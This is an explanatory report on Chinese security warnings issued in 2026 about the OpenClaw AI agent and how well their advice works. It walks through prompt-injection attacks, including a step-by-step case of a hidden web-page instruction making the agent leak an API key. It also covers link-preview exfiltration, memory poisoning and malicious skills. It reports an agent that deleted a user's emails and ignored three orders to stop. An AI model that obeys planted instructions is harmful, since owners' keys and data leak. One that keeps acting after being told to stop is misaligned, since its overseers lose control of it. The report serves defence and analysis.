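# Chinese security guidelines for OpenClaw-style AI agents, March 2026

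## OpenClaw, its spread in China and the bodies that responded

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that takes instructions by chat message and carries them out on a computer, using a large language model to work out the steps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025. In February and March 2026 it spread quickly in China, where people nicknamed it "lobster" after its red logo. Between 5 February and 31 March, several Chinese ministries and their technical centres published warnings and guidance on using it safely. Press reports in March also said that state agencies, state enterprises and banks had been told to keep it off office computers.

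### How a message becomes an action

OpenClaw contains no language model. The user installs it on a laptop or a rented cloud server and connects it to a model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Kang (2026) describes one use in *“养龙虾”突然爆火！你准备好了吗？*, a Xiamen newspaper feature on the craze. Chen Yongwei, an AI engineer, gave OpenClaw the network address of his home security camera and told it to check for small animals and report back. OpenClaw installed the software libraries it needed, wrote all the code itself and produced a "garage cat inspection report".

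A request like Chen's first reaches the Gateway, the OpenClaw process that receives messages and passes them on. According to *Gateway architecture* in OpenClaw's official documentation, one Gateway runs continuously on each machine and maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services. A textbook from Tsinghua University Press also lists WeChat and the Chinese workplace app Feishu.

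By default, the Gateway listens on port 18789 at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for AI agents that uses OpenClaw as its case study, describes the port as dynamically assigned, which conflicts with the official documentation. The address matters more than the port, and *ASTELD* also notes that faulty set-ups frequently leave it as 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from any network the machine is on. If the machine has a public internet address, anyone online can then reach the Gateway, and that running copy is called an exposed instance. The Gateway can require a password or token before letting anyone control it, but an owner can switch that check off.

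Next, OpenClaw assembles the text that the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation as of October 2026, this text is built from a base prompt, background files, the conversation history and the available skills. A skill is an add-on, usually a folder with a page of instructions and sometimes code, that tells OpenClaw how to do a particular task. Chinese documents also call it a plugin or skill pack. Users can write their own skills or download other people's from ClawHub, a public marketplace that had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026, according to *ASTELD*.

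The model then returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. OpenClaw checks that the call has the right format, then executes it. The format check doesn't catch unwise commands. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the Gateway sends to the chat. In the October 2026 version, the default time limit for a single attempt was 48 hours.

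The model receives everything in this cycle as text, including the user's commands and the contents of web pages. This allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or document so that an agent reading it treats them as commands.

### The access it needs

In its March alert, China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, said OpenClaw can read the local file system and the computer's environment variables (settings where programs often keep passwords and keys), call outside services, and install extensions to itself (carried in English in GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw*, 2026). A risk analysis on Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's website, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, also lists login credentials, browser history, cookies and every file and folder on the system as accessible to the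 agent. Owners can also attach a phone, which gives the agent commands for the phone's camera, screen and location.

The owner's settings determine how much of this a given copy has. OpenClaw displays a warning during installation, which a developer reproduced in the forum post *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*. The warning describes the software as "a hobby project and still in beta", able to read files and run actions "if tools are enabled", and advises people who are not comfortable with basic security not to run it. It also recommends least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

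That rule also limits what OpenClaw can do. Chen's cat report required access to a camera, permission to install software and permission to run code that nobody had reviewed. If he had withheld any one of the three, he would probably have got no report. The access that makes OpenClaw risky is largely the access that makes it worth installing, so any advice to restrict that access also makes OpenClaw less useful.

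The security problem is much smaller with an ordinary chatbot. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), an analysis for foreign businesses, describes such a chatbot as answering each message once and then waiting for the next. OpenClaw plans, acts, checks the result and acts again, and it can keep working while its owner is offline. It also keeps its memory and permissions between sessions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) attributes the software's security and privacy risks to this design as a whole, as well as to individual bugs.

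If a chatbot recommends deleting the wrong folder, a person still has to delete it, whereas an agent may delete it before anyone reads the reply. Kang recounts that a director at Meta had OpenClaw tidy a mailbox, and it deleted hundreds of emails and continued despite three orders to stop.

### From hobby project to "raising lobsters"

Steinberger first published the software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a trademark complaint, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Several of the Chinese warnings also list the older names because copies installed in January still carried them.

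The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) that the project gained more than 85,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, in about a week at the end of January. By 2 March the figure was 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Steinberger announced on 14 February that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

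Developers in China were the first to take up OpenClaw, and heise's *AI bot hype in China* describes them building products on it through the New Year holidays in the second half of February. The general public followed within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday afternoon in early March, where the company's engineers helped students, retirees and office workers install OpenClaw on their laptops. In Xiamen, the founder of a small AI company told Kang that people used to queue at sales offices to buy flats and now queued at companies to ask about "lobsters" (OpenClaw agents). Her firm planned an evening talk for 30 people, and 200 came, including parents with children.

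Users called running OpenClaw "raising a lobster". Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) traces the phrase to the software's logo and credits the phrase with helping OpenClaw spread. Interest in OpenClaw also reached the annual sessions of China's parliament and its political advisory body in March. Zhou Hongyi, a member of the advisory body and founder of the security company 360, praised the idea of everyone having an assistant on their own computer.

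Low cost was one reason OpenClaw could spread so far in China. An agent calls its model many times for a single task, so the costs add up. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) put the cost of two tasks at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one, more than 60 times as much. This is only one comparison, and prices vary with the task, but a gap that large would matter to a student or a shopkeeper.

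Convenience also helped OpenClaw spread. China's main cloud platforms offered one-click deployment, which put a working copy on a rented server without the user touching a command line. This probably made the security problem worse, because a rented server often has a public internet address, while a laptop at home usually sits behind a router, and because people who install software with one click don't have to learn what its settings do. Still, Global Voices found that in less than a month many non-technical users had given up on local agents as too difficult, slow and expensive to set up.

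### Who issued the warnings

MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) described the issuers as "technical units" affiliated with China's central authorities. This fits most of them, because they monitor networks, collect reports of software flaws and give advice, while the ministry or agency above them generally holds the power to punish companies.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms, internet services and much of manufacturing. It runs the NVDB, a platform for sharing information on cyber threats and vulnerabilities, which English-language reports call the National Vulnerability Database. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them within two days to this platform, which then organises the response. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center,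 which also belongs to the MIIT, covers the security of factories and industrial control systems.

CNCERT works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. It monitors attacks, publishes alerts and coordinates the response to incidents. Unlike the Cyberspace Administration, it cannot issue fines. CNCERT's partner on one of the March documents, the Cyber Security Association of China, is an industry body with no regulatory powers.

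The National Network and Information Security Information Center (the notification centre) is part of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The centre gathers and circulates information about threats, and the police can inspect networks and investigate computer crime. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage and has its own investigative powers.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts technical standards, most of which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The People's Bank of China (the central bank) and the National Financial Regulatory Administration supervise banks, and both can penalise institutions that ignore their rules.

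### The timeline

The published documents cluster in March. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) dates CNCERT's alert to Tuesday 10 March, and Caixin's *MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) dates the NVDB's to a day later. The industrial notice followed on 13 March, according to GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026). Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026) dates the joint guide to Sunday 22 March.

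| Date (2026) | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | NVDB | First warning on OpenClaw's security risks |
| 10 March | CNCERT | Risk alert on the secure use of OpenClaw |
| 11 March | NVDB | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
| 13 March | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center | Risk notice for the industrial sector |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China | Practice guide on safe use |
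| 31 March | TC260 | Draft standard |

The police, the state security ministry and financial-sector bodies also issued warnings. The instruction to the state sector is not in the table because it became public around 11 March through press reports rather than as a published document.

### The first warning, 5 February

The NVDB issued its first warning six days after the software took the name OpenClaw and about a month before the queue in Shenzhen. The warning's title translates as "Warning on guarding against the security risks of the OpenClaw open-source AI agent". Reuters reported that the NVDB's monitoring had found OpenClaw deployments with "high security risks" under default or poorly chosen settings, which could lead to cyberattacks and data leaks (Shi, Che and Goh, 2026, *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*).

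According to Kang, the NVDB considered OpenClaw's "trust boundary" unclear, meaning roughly that the software does not clearly separate the people and material it should obey from those it should not. OpenClaw also makes decisions on its own and uses the computer's resources to carry them out. Someone who gives it misleading instructions, or takes it over, could therefore get it to do things its owner never authorised.

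The NVDB asked those deploying OpenClaw to check thoroughly whether their copy was reachable from the public internet and to close any public access they did not need. It also asked them to strengthen identity checks, access controls, data encryption and security auditing (recording what the software does and reviewing those records). In these accounts, the NVDB warned against careless deployment but left people free to use the software.

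This was reasonable advice for the developers and companies who made up much of OpenClaw's Chinese following in early February, but nearly all of it was work for a system administrator. A retiree who had a Tencent engineer install the program in March would be unlikely to know what port 18789 was or whether it was open.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *“龙虾”智能体更新后依然存在安全风险 专家最新提示*, a state television report of 10 March, relayed advice from an expert at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the MIIT. The expert mentioned the February warning and cautioned that installing the latest version would fix known flaws but not remove the risk. The official appeal to use OpenClaw prudently had widened to cover party and government bodies, companies and individual users. CNCERT published its own alert the same day.

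## The emergency response centre's alert of 10 March

CNCERT published its alert on the evening of 10 March, according to China Daily. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) cites the centre's official WeChat account, and the news site Huanqiu had the full Chinese text online by 19:33 Beijing time. The short text contains an introduction, four risks and four groups of measures. CNCERT addressed it to "relevant organisations and individual users" and recommended the measures without setting a deadline or mentioning penalties.

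Some English-language pages give later dates for the alert. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *China* (2026) gives 12 March, and a security vendor's article, *Your AI Agent Might Be Leaking Your Data. Here’s the OpenClaw Story*, gives 14 March. ThaiCERT, Thailand's emergency response team, relayed the warning on 16 March in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). All three describe the alert of 10 March, and the later dates probably reflect when each publisher reported it.

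CNCERT's main complaint was that OpenClaw has extensive access to the computer but its default security settings are "extremely fragile", in China Daily's translation, or "relatively weak", in TechNode's. An attacker who found a way in could easily take full control. CNCERT didn't specify which settings it meant, and the criticism fits some better than others. The Gateway's default address blocks connections from other machines, and according to OpenClaw's security documentation from May 2026, the Gateway also requires a login token. But by default OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval, which the documentation describes as intentional. Older versions may have been less secure. Shanghai Jian Qiao University, in a notice that reuses much of CNCERT's wording, warned that early versions accepted connections from any network by default.

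### The four risks

CNCERT listed prompt injection first, warning that a web page with hidden instructions could lead OpenClaw to leak the user's system keys. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) says these instructions are typically hidden in white text or in comments in the page's code, which a program can read but a person looking at the page can't see. In a test described in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a web page disguised as a security notice made OpenClaw print "Hello World!" instead of doing what the user had asked. That output was harmless, but the same method could be used to make OpenClaw read a file.

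*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* relates the danger to the Rule of Two, a guideline that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted material, access sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world. OpenClaw does all three by design.

Mistaken operations can happen without an attacker. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw may misunderstand what a user wants and permanently delete emails or core production data. For instance, if someone asks it to clear out old messages, the model has to decide which ones count as old, and OpenClaw's format check would not catch a wrong guess. Shanghai Jian Qiao University added that such errors are especially noticeable with small or outdated models.

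Poisoned skills are skills written or altered to do harm. CNCERT wrote that several skills for OpenClaw were malicious or potentially unsafe, and could steal keys or install a backdoor. The computer would then become a "broiler chicken", Chinese slang for a machine that someone else controls remotely. A skill can do this because it works through the access the owner has already given OpenClaw. A harmless skill can also turn harmful in a later update, which is presumably why CNCERT recommended switching off automatic updates. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported further cases in June, two of which stole information from Macs.

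The last risk was software vulnerabilities, which are programming errors that let an attacker do something the software should prevent. CNCERT mentioned several publicly known ones of medium and high severity but did not name them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25474*, a Croatian database entry, describes a vulnerability in OpenClaw version 2026.1.30 and earlier. In one optional set-up, OpenClaw could accept messages without checking that they came from Telegram, so an attacker able to reach the right address could forge a message from the owner. Developers can patch a missing check like this, but prompt injection is harder to remove. *Taming OpenClaw* calls it a structural vulnerability of agents that retrieve outside material.

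### How a web page can leak a key

Suppose an owner keeps an API key, the code that lets OpenClaw use a paid language model, as plain text in an environment variable. The owner asks OpenClaw to summarise a web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to collect the computer's environment variables and send them to an outside address.

1. OpenClaw fetches the page and passes all its text to the model, including the hidden part.
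2. The model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task and returns a tool call to read the environment variables.
3. OpenClaw runs the command without asking the owner, and the result, including the key, goes back to the model.
4. The model returns a second tool call, which sends the key to the attacker.
5. The model writes an ordinary summary, and the owner notices nothing.

The attacker can now use the model at the owner's expense. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) describes nearly the same attack, with an emailed project report instead of the web page. In its tests, some models carried out the hidden commands when adequate defences were missing.

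CNCERT's measures would have very different effects on this attack:

| Measure in the alert | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Keep the management port off the public internet | None |
| Identity checks and access control | None |
| Isolate OpenClaw, for example in a container | Limits the damage, and stops the leak if the container has no key in it |
| Keep plain-text keys out of environment variables | Stops the leak, unless OpenClaw can read the key somewhere else |
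| Keep full logs and audit them | Limits the damage afterwards |
| Install only signed skills from trusted sources, with automatic updates off | None |
| Install updates and security patches promptly | Little or none |

Closing the port and checking identities keep strangers from giving OpenClaw orders, but they don't stop this attack, because the owner gave the order and OpenClaw fetched the page itself. Vetting skills doesn't help either, because the attack doesn't involve one. The attack also doesn't need a software bug. The OpenClaw project usually closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past another safeguard, and its documentation says that "prompt injection is not solved".

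Moving the key is the most direct remedy, but CNCERT didn't say where to put it. A plain-text file would be little better. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* warns that the agent can still read credentials in any file it can inspect, so the attacker would only have to change the hidden instruction. OpenClaw's May documentation recommended passing secrets through environment variables or configuration files on the Gateway's machine, to keep them out of prompts. That is hard to reconcile with CNCERT's advice, and it is much safer if the agent's commands run somewhere else. By August OpenClaw also documented a shared store for secrets and a proxy with a list of permitted outgoing traffic.

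A container is an environment with its own files and restricted access to the rest of the computer. How much it helps depends on what the owner puts inside. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the software can run its commands in a container that by default has no internet access and doesn't inherit the host's environment variables. The command in the example would then find no key. But the owner has to turn this feature on, and installing extra software in the container requires opening its network access. If the owner instead puts all of OpenClaw in a container, with the key and an internet connection, the attacker still gets the key, and the container protects only the files outside it. Anthropic similarly warns that isolating its coding agent, Claude Code, can still leave any data the agent can read open to leaks if outgoing traffic is allowed.

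OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative but notes that its container images listen on an exposed address. An owner who follows CNCERT's advice on containers therefore also needs its advice on ports and identity checks.

The owner could find the two unexpected commands in the logs and cancel the key. However, a student running OpenClaw on a laptop probably won't read the logs.

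The alert did not recommend having a person approve risky actions, although such approval could have stopped this attack and some mistaken deletions. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a version of this safeguard on a real OpenClaw installation. They combined a filter on incoming text with a check on each tool call, which blocked some calls and sent others to a human. With one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, this combination stopped every attack in their test set and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls in ordinary tasks. They had designed the rules around those attacks, so the defence would probably do worse against new ones.

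Without the defence, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models OpenClaw used. Success rates against the two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, fell within the range for the American ones. Instructions planted in a public web post failed every time with four of the models and worked in 20% of 50 attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messages from strangers in a group chat worked every time with all five, at least partly because OpenClaw presented them to the model the same way as the owner's. CNCERT's alert uses a web page as its example, the channel these models resisted best, and doesn't mention group chats. Still, a web page costs an attacker very little and any number of agents may read it, so even a low success rate could make the attack worthwhile.

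An attack can also work without a suspicious command. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a test in which an email quotes what looks like a standard office procedure. The agent follows it and pastes an API key and a database password into its reply.

### The harm CNCERT described, and its evidence

CNCERT warned that individuals could lose photos, documents, chat records, payment account details and API keys. It said attackers could obtain core business data, trade secrets and code repositories in critical sectors such as finance and energy, or halt entire business systems there. The Chinese text lists these consequences under vulnerabilities, although poisoned skills could cause most of the same harm.

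The alert does not separate its measures by type of user, and like the NVDB's February advice, they mostly suit a system administrator. Cui reported that CNCERT's joint guide of 22 March did make this separation.

The alert gives little evidence of past harm. CNCERT wrote that improper installation and use had already led to "some serious security risks", which is weaker than saying that people had suffered losses. Global Times rendered this in English as "several cases involving serious security risks", which sounds more like a count of incidents. CNCERT named no incident, victim or sum of money. Its firmest claims were that malicious skills existed and that researchers had disclosed vulnerabilities. It described prompt injection and mistaken deletion only as possibilities.

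CNCERT could have used at least one public case, the deletion of the Meta employee's emails, which ForkLog's *China’s Cyber Centre Warns of OpenClaw Risks Amidst National Surge* (2026) dates to February, weeks before the alert. CNCERT may also have had reports from inside China that it chose not to publish, but the alert gives no indication of them. Later tests confirmed that the attacks it described were technically realistic, but the alert doesn't show how many Chinese users they had affected.

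### What news sites added

Several details that readers may associate with the alert come from the press. The Hacker News, a security news site, followed its summary of the alert with a finding from the company PromptArmor about link previews, the summaries that apps such as Telegram and Discord display under a link. An attacker can use prompt injection to make OpenClaw write a link with secret data in its address. When the messaging app fetches the preview, it sends that data to the attacker's server, even if the user doesn't click the link. In the example above, the preview request would replace the second tool call. Cutting off the container's internet access would not block this attack, because the messaging app makes the connection.

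The Hacker News also named ClawHub as a place where attackers could upload malicious skills, whereas CNCERT named no marketplace. The same article covered fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub that carried password-stealing software, which CNCERT did not list as a danger.

The Hacker News later reported a case much closer to CNCERT's warning, this time involving a large company. According to its article *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December that it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The company had used these prompts as part of its measures against abuse.

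Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, also cited a developer's social media post about a friend who used OpenClaw. According to the post, the friend had exposed a browser to the public internet through remote desktop software, and a few days later fraudulent payments nearly maxed out the friend's credit card. The story is second-hand and doesn't establish that the exposed browser led to the fraud. If it did, the attacker got in through the remote desktop connection, which the alert's advice on OpenClaw's own port would not have closed.

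## The industry ministry's six dos and six don'ts of 11 March

On 11 March, the day after CNCERT's alert, the NVDB published a longer text with "six dos and six don'ts" in its title. CNCERT had given all readers the same list of measures, but the NVDB described four common uses of OpenClaw, with the risks and countermeasures for each, before giving six pairs of advice for all users. It also recommended that humans approve risky actions, which CNCERT had not done.

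The NVDB drew up the text with AI agent providers, operators of vulnerability-reporting platforms, and cybersecurity firms, none of which it named. They presumably knew the software well, but some probably also had a commercial interest in its spread. Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) noted that Tencent had launched a range of OpenClaw products on 10 March. The next day, the National Supercomputing Internet, a computing platform, offered each user 10 million free tokens (the units of text by which providers meter model use) for OpenClaw. It isn't known whether either helped draft the text. A group that included agent providers was unlikely to advise against using OpenClaw, and the NVDB wrote the whole text for people who had already decided to use it.

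### Four ways of using OpenClaw

In the office scenario, a company connects OpenClaw to its management systems so the agent can analyse data, process documents and help with administration and finance. The main dangers the NVDB saw were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something the company installs, such as a skill, and intrusions that spread from a compromised agent to other machines on the internal network and the databases connected to it. A company that keeps no record of the agent's actions may also fail an audit.

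The NVDB advised companies to put OpenClaw on its own network segment, a part of the network with controlled connections to the rest, and to keep it away from critical production systems. It said companies should test OpenClaw before deployment, give it only the permissions it needs, block unnecessary access to other segments and devices, and keep full logs. It also said nobody should use an unapproved OpenClaw agent on the internal network.

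Putting the agent on a separate network segment protects systems it doesn't need to use. This gives less protection to the finance database that the agent has to query, and none against misuse by colleagues who share the agent. OpenClaw's security documentation assumes one trusted operator per Gateway and advises owners to treat everyone who can message an agent as having all of that agent's access. If a company connects an agent to its payroll and lets 30 employees message the agent, a trainee may be able to find out the director's salary by asking it. The documentation recommends separate Gateways and credentials for people who don't trust each other, but the NVDB didn't mention this.

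In software development and operations, companies and individuals use OpenClaw to turn ordinary language into commands for writing and running code, inspecting devices, backing up configurations and monitoring systems. The NVDB warned that OpenClaw might run unauthorised commands, or that an attacker might hijack the device. The agent could also reveal passwords, the network's layout or which ports are open, all of which would help with a later attack. The NVDB advised against installing OpenClaw directly in a production environment, meaning live systems that staff or customers depend on. It preferred a sandbox or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. It also ruled out giving the agent administrator rights, and asked for a blacklist of dangerous commands and human approval of important operations.

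A blacklist stops only the commands listed on it. If the usual command for deleting files is blocked, the agent can still write a short script that deletes them another way. It might do this even if no attacker is involved, because its first attempt failed. Human approval is a better safeguard here, as long as the rule covers every kind of deletion and not just one command.

In the third scenario, a personal assistant runs on a home computer and its owner messages it from a phone. It manages personal information, handles daily chores and sorts the owner's digital belongings. The risks the NVDB listed were prompt injection, attacks over the internet, keys stored in plain text, and excessive permissions that allow someone to read, change or delete any file.

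English-language coverage misreported this scenario. *China issues new safety rules for OpenClaw* (2026) stated that connecting a messaging app could grant excessive permissions, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* repeated the claim. The Chinese text mentions the messaging app when describing how the agent is used, and treats excessive permissions as a separate risk. A messaging app may give strangers another way to reach the agent, but the owner's settings determine which files the agent can open.

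The NVDB told these owners to give OpenClaw access only to the folders it needs, connect through an encrypted channel and block unnecessary internet access. It also told them to block dangerous commands or require a second confirmation, and to encrypt API keys, configuration files and important personal information.

Encryption is probably the hardest of these for a home user. OpenClaw by default stores API keys in plain text in a local configuration file, according to *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Encrypting that file helps protect the keys if a thief takes the laptop or copies a backup. But OpenClaw has to decrypt a key to use it, so an attacker who already controls the running agent may still get it. The university's simpler instructions were to replace the keys and never put personal passwords in the file.

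In the last scenario, companies or individuals let OpenClaw fetch market data, analyse strategies and place trades. An attacker could bypass the identity check and take over the account, or steal the trading credentials through a malicious plugin. The NVDB also warned of memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. For example, a planted note might give a spending limit ten times higher than the real one, and the agent might act on it days later. In an extreme case, an out-of-control agent could place orders repeatedly.

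The NVDB asked for isolation, official components, monitoring of the whole process, human review and an emergency stop. For the stop, it used the Chinese word for a circuit breaker, which stock exchanges use to halt trading after a sharp fall. It didn't say what should trigger the stop or which "key operations" need a second confirmation. Traders who have to approve every order lose most of the benefit of automatic trading, so in practice they would have to set a threshold, such as a sum of money, above which orders need approval. Many small wrong orders could then pass without review, so traders would also need a limit on total losses or on orders per minute.

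### The six pairs of advice

The second half of the text applies to all four uses. Each pair has a heading, one or more things to do and something to avoid.

| Subject | Do | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Official latest version | Download the latest stable version from official channels and turn on update reminders; back up before upgrading, then restart and check that the patch works | Use third-party mirrors or old versions |
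| Internet exposure | Check regularly for exposure, and take an exposed instance offline at once | Expose OpenClaw to the internet |
| Least privilege | Grant only necessary access; require confirmation for deleting files, sending data or changing system settings; preferably use a container or virtual machine | Deploy it with an administrator account |
| Skills | Be careful with ClawHub downloads, and review a skill's code before installing it | Use skills that ask for a ZIP download, a shell script or a password |
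| Social engineering and browser hijacking | Use a browser sandbox and web filters, and turn on log auditing; if something looks suspicious, disconnect the Gateway and reset passwords | Visit unknown websites, click unfamiliar links or read untrusted documents |
| Long-term protection | Patch regularly, follow security notices and use security software | Turn off detailed logging |

Old versions are dangerous because attackers can look up their flaws. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government's security operations centre, describes a critical flaw in versions before 2026.1.29 that let a malicious website hijack a developer's agent without the developer doing anything. A mirror, a copy of the software on somebody else's server, may be out of date or altered by its operator. DoNews reported the launch of an official Chinese mirror only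 on 3 April, so the Chinese mirrors available in March were probably run by third parties. The NVDB didn't say whether a cloud company's one-click version counted as an official channel, although many people in China got OpenClaw that way.

It also didn't mention paid installers. Guiyang Evening News' *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026) reported that demand for home installation at 500 yuan (about $72) exceeded supply. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned its staff and students that such installers might plant malicious software or steal API keys. A customer who needs a stranger to install OpenClaw is unlikely to notice an altered copy.

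The advice on exposure concerns outside access to the Gateway. UCAS put the number of exposed instances worldwide at more than 340,000. The NVDB allowed an exception for owners who really need remote access. They can use an encrypted connection such as SSH, accept connections only from certain addresses, and log in with a strong password, a certificate or a hardware key. The NVDB also told owners to check for exposure but didn't explain how. UCAS provided a command that shows whether the Gateway is listening on 0.0.0.0 instead of its safer default address.

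Least privilege limits the damage when something goes wrong. OpenClaw has the same rights as the account that runs it, so under an administrator account a hijacked agent can change almost anything on the computer. UCAS recommended a separate account with few rights. The confirmation step could have stopped the API key leak described in the previous section, but it works only if OpenClaw recognises that a command sends data and the owner reads the request. Someone who gets 50 such requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

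Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful, for instance with a fake login page. Browser hijacking is a serious danger with OpenClaw because the browser it operates may already be logged in to the owner's email or shop accounts. Disconnecting the Gateway stops further orders from reaching the agent, and changing passwords makes stolen ones useless. The NVDB mentioned only passwords, but the owner should replace API keys as well, since an attacker who has copied a key can use it from any computer.

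Detailed logs matter because OpenClaw can work while its owner is asleep, and without logs the owner may never learn which files it opened. Antivirus software is a weaker protection because it is good at recognising harmful files, while a hijacked OpenClaw is a legitimate program running commands that may look normal.

According to tech360.tv's *China Issues OpenClaw Safety Rules*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, the NVDB also supplied instructions for restricting internet access, scanning files and uninstalling the software. The People's Daily version that the news site Huanqiu republished contains none of these instructions, which would have helped a beginner more than the advice to reduce exposure. Guiyang Evening News found that some people were already paying 199 yuan to have OpenClaw removed.

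### The academy's warning about updates

The six pairs closely follow advice that experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had given state television the day before. Wang and Sun reported that the experts began by warning users not to treat patches and new versions as a permanent solution. The NVDB did not repeat this warning.

The experts gave several reasons why upgrading isn't enough. In any version of OpenClaw, the model can misinterpret an instruction and delete something. A malicious skill can steal data even from an up-to-date copy, and the experts said ClawHub lacked strict review. An upgrade also doesn't correct the owner's choices, such as exposing the instance, using an administrator account or storing keys in plain text. Finally, attackers keep changing their methods.

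In mid-March, BitPush's *China Information and Communication Research Institute, in collaboration with universities* reported that the academy, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University had found a high-risk flaw in OpenClaw. The part of OpenClaw that runs commands did not strictly "escape" (mark as plain data) the details in them, so an attacker could disguise an extra command as, say, part of a file name. BitPush relied on unnamed market reports, so its account is uncertain. If the flaw was in the version current on 11 March, users who had followed the NVDB's first piece of advice that day still had it.

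Updates can also cause problems. DoNews reported that a major update on 24 March disabled many plugins, including the one for WeChat. Owners who had made a backup first, as the NVDB advised, could go back, but only by running an old version, which the NVDB advised against. In the summer, the project released no updates for almost seven weeks. *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了* (ifanr, 2026) reported that the pause was to prepare version 2.0, which came out on 31 August with changes to security and permissions. It contained more than 16,000 sets of code changes, about half of all those in OpenClaw's history. A release that large probably fixes many old flaws and adds some new ones. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress*, said that AI companies release features so quickly that security researchers struggle to keep up.

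Updates still matter, because the flaw that WASOC described was critical and a newer version fixed it. But a beginner who reads the NVDB's list from the top could easily conclude that the first item matters most, even though an up-to-date copy with an open port and administrator rights is still an easy target.

The academy summed up its approach as "least privilege, active defence, continuous auditing". Ji reports in *China vows stricter AI safeguards as OpenClaw sparks security fears* that Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, named the same three principles for AI agents at the China Development Forum. The experts also asked anyone who found a flaw or suffered an attack to report it to the NVDB. The NVDB's text omits one of their recommendations, to turn on OpenClaw's rate limits.

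### Reviewing a skill's code

A developer can read a short skill's code in a few minutes, but most of the people queuing for help with installation could not, and the NVDB offered them no alternative.

Even people who can read code may not be able to tell whether a skill is safe. A skill can consist entirely of written instructions, so a reviewer has to guess what a model will do with them. One example on ClawHub is *OpenClaw Security Guide*, by the user huamu668, which contains instructions for making an agent safer. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, rated it "Benign". OpenClaw's own scan rated it "Suspicious" with medium confidence, partly because the guide needed credentials for a private GitHub store and lasting control of the whole computer. Both ratings are defensible, since the guide openly stated its purpose but required the kind of access that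 the NVDB warned against.

The "don't" in this pair is much more practical. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media accounts. They came with convincing documentation that led victims to download the malware. A request to download a ZIP file, run a script or type in a password is a typical sign of this trick, and users can spot it without knowing how to program. The rule is worthwhile for beginners, even though it will miss skills that hide harmful instructions in their own text and exclude some honest skills that need a script to install a tool.

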